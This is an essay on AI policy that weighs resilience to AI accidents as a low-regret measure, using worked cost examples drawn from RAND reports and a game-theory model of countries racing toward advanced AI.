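Some policies are worth adopting however likely a short takeoff is. Suppose a measure costs 0.2 units and prevents losses of 0.5 units if AI is an ordinary technology and 2 units if takeoff is short. The benefit exceeds the cost in both cases, so officials can support the measure without agreeing on a forecast. Brian Jackson of RAND argues that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents and misuse, is one such measure and could also help a country outcompete its rivals.

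*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and spread before anyone can stop them. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects frequent accidents. He therefore thinks countries should compete for net benefit, meaning the benefits of AI minus the harm from its accidents.

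He illustrates this with a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5 percent lower accident costs. As an invented example, suppose AI brings each country 100 units a year, and accidents cost the leader 90 and the follower 85.5. The leader gains 10 a year and the follower gains 14.5. If the follower starts two years late, its cumulative gains overtake the leader's about four and a half years after it starts. If accidents cost the leader 105, the leader loses 5 a year and the follower gains 0.25.

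The result depends on accidents costing nearly as much as AI is worth. If accidents cost the leader only 10 units a year, the follower would gain 90.5 a year to the leader's 90 and would need 360 years to make up a two-year delay. Resilience would still save money, but it wouldn't change who was ahead. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when accidents are mild.

He also sets aside the extreme cases, in which the first country gets a huge and lasting advantage or AI causes human extinction. Other RAND authors address the danger of the transition more directly. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*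 proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Most of Jackson's measures are ordinary. Companies can limit how many orders a purchasing agent may place in an hour. Power and communications operators can keep manual backups in case an AI system fails. Data center owners can develop ways to stop one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down the whole site, and local officials can find out whether they can legally order an owner to do so. Many of these measures would work even if nobody knew whether a foreign government, a criminal or a malfunctioning agent had caused the trouble. But they cost money. A utility that keeps people trained to run the grid by hand has to pay them every year, even if it never needs them.

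A policy isn't low-regret just because its supporters call it safe under any forecast. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes resilience, but also extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks. Extending the lead may be a good idea, but if it is done through strict chip controls, the break-even chance could be anywhere from 10 to 75 percent, depending on the controls' side effects.

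Resilience can also encourage racing. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries hold back because they fear accidents, and resilience makes accidents less harmful. With the payoffs used above, racing is the better choice if the harm from accidents is below 2 units. If both countries became resilient enough to cut that harm from 3 to 1.5, each would do better to race whatever the other did, and both would end up with 4.5 units. That is more than the 3 units each would get from racing without resilience, but less than the 6 each would get if both held back. Jackson lists support for the race to advanced AI among the advantages of resilience, but it is a disadvantage for anyone hoping for an agreement with China.
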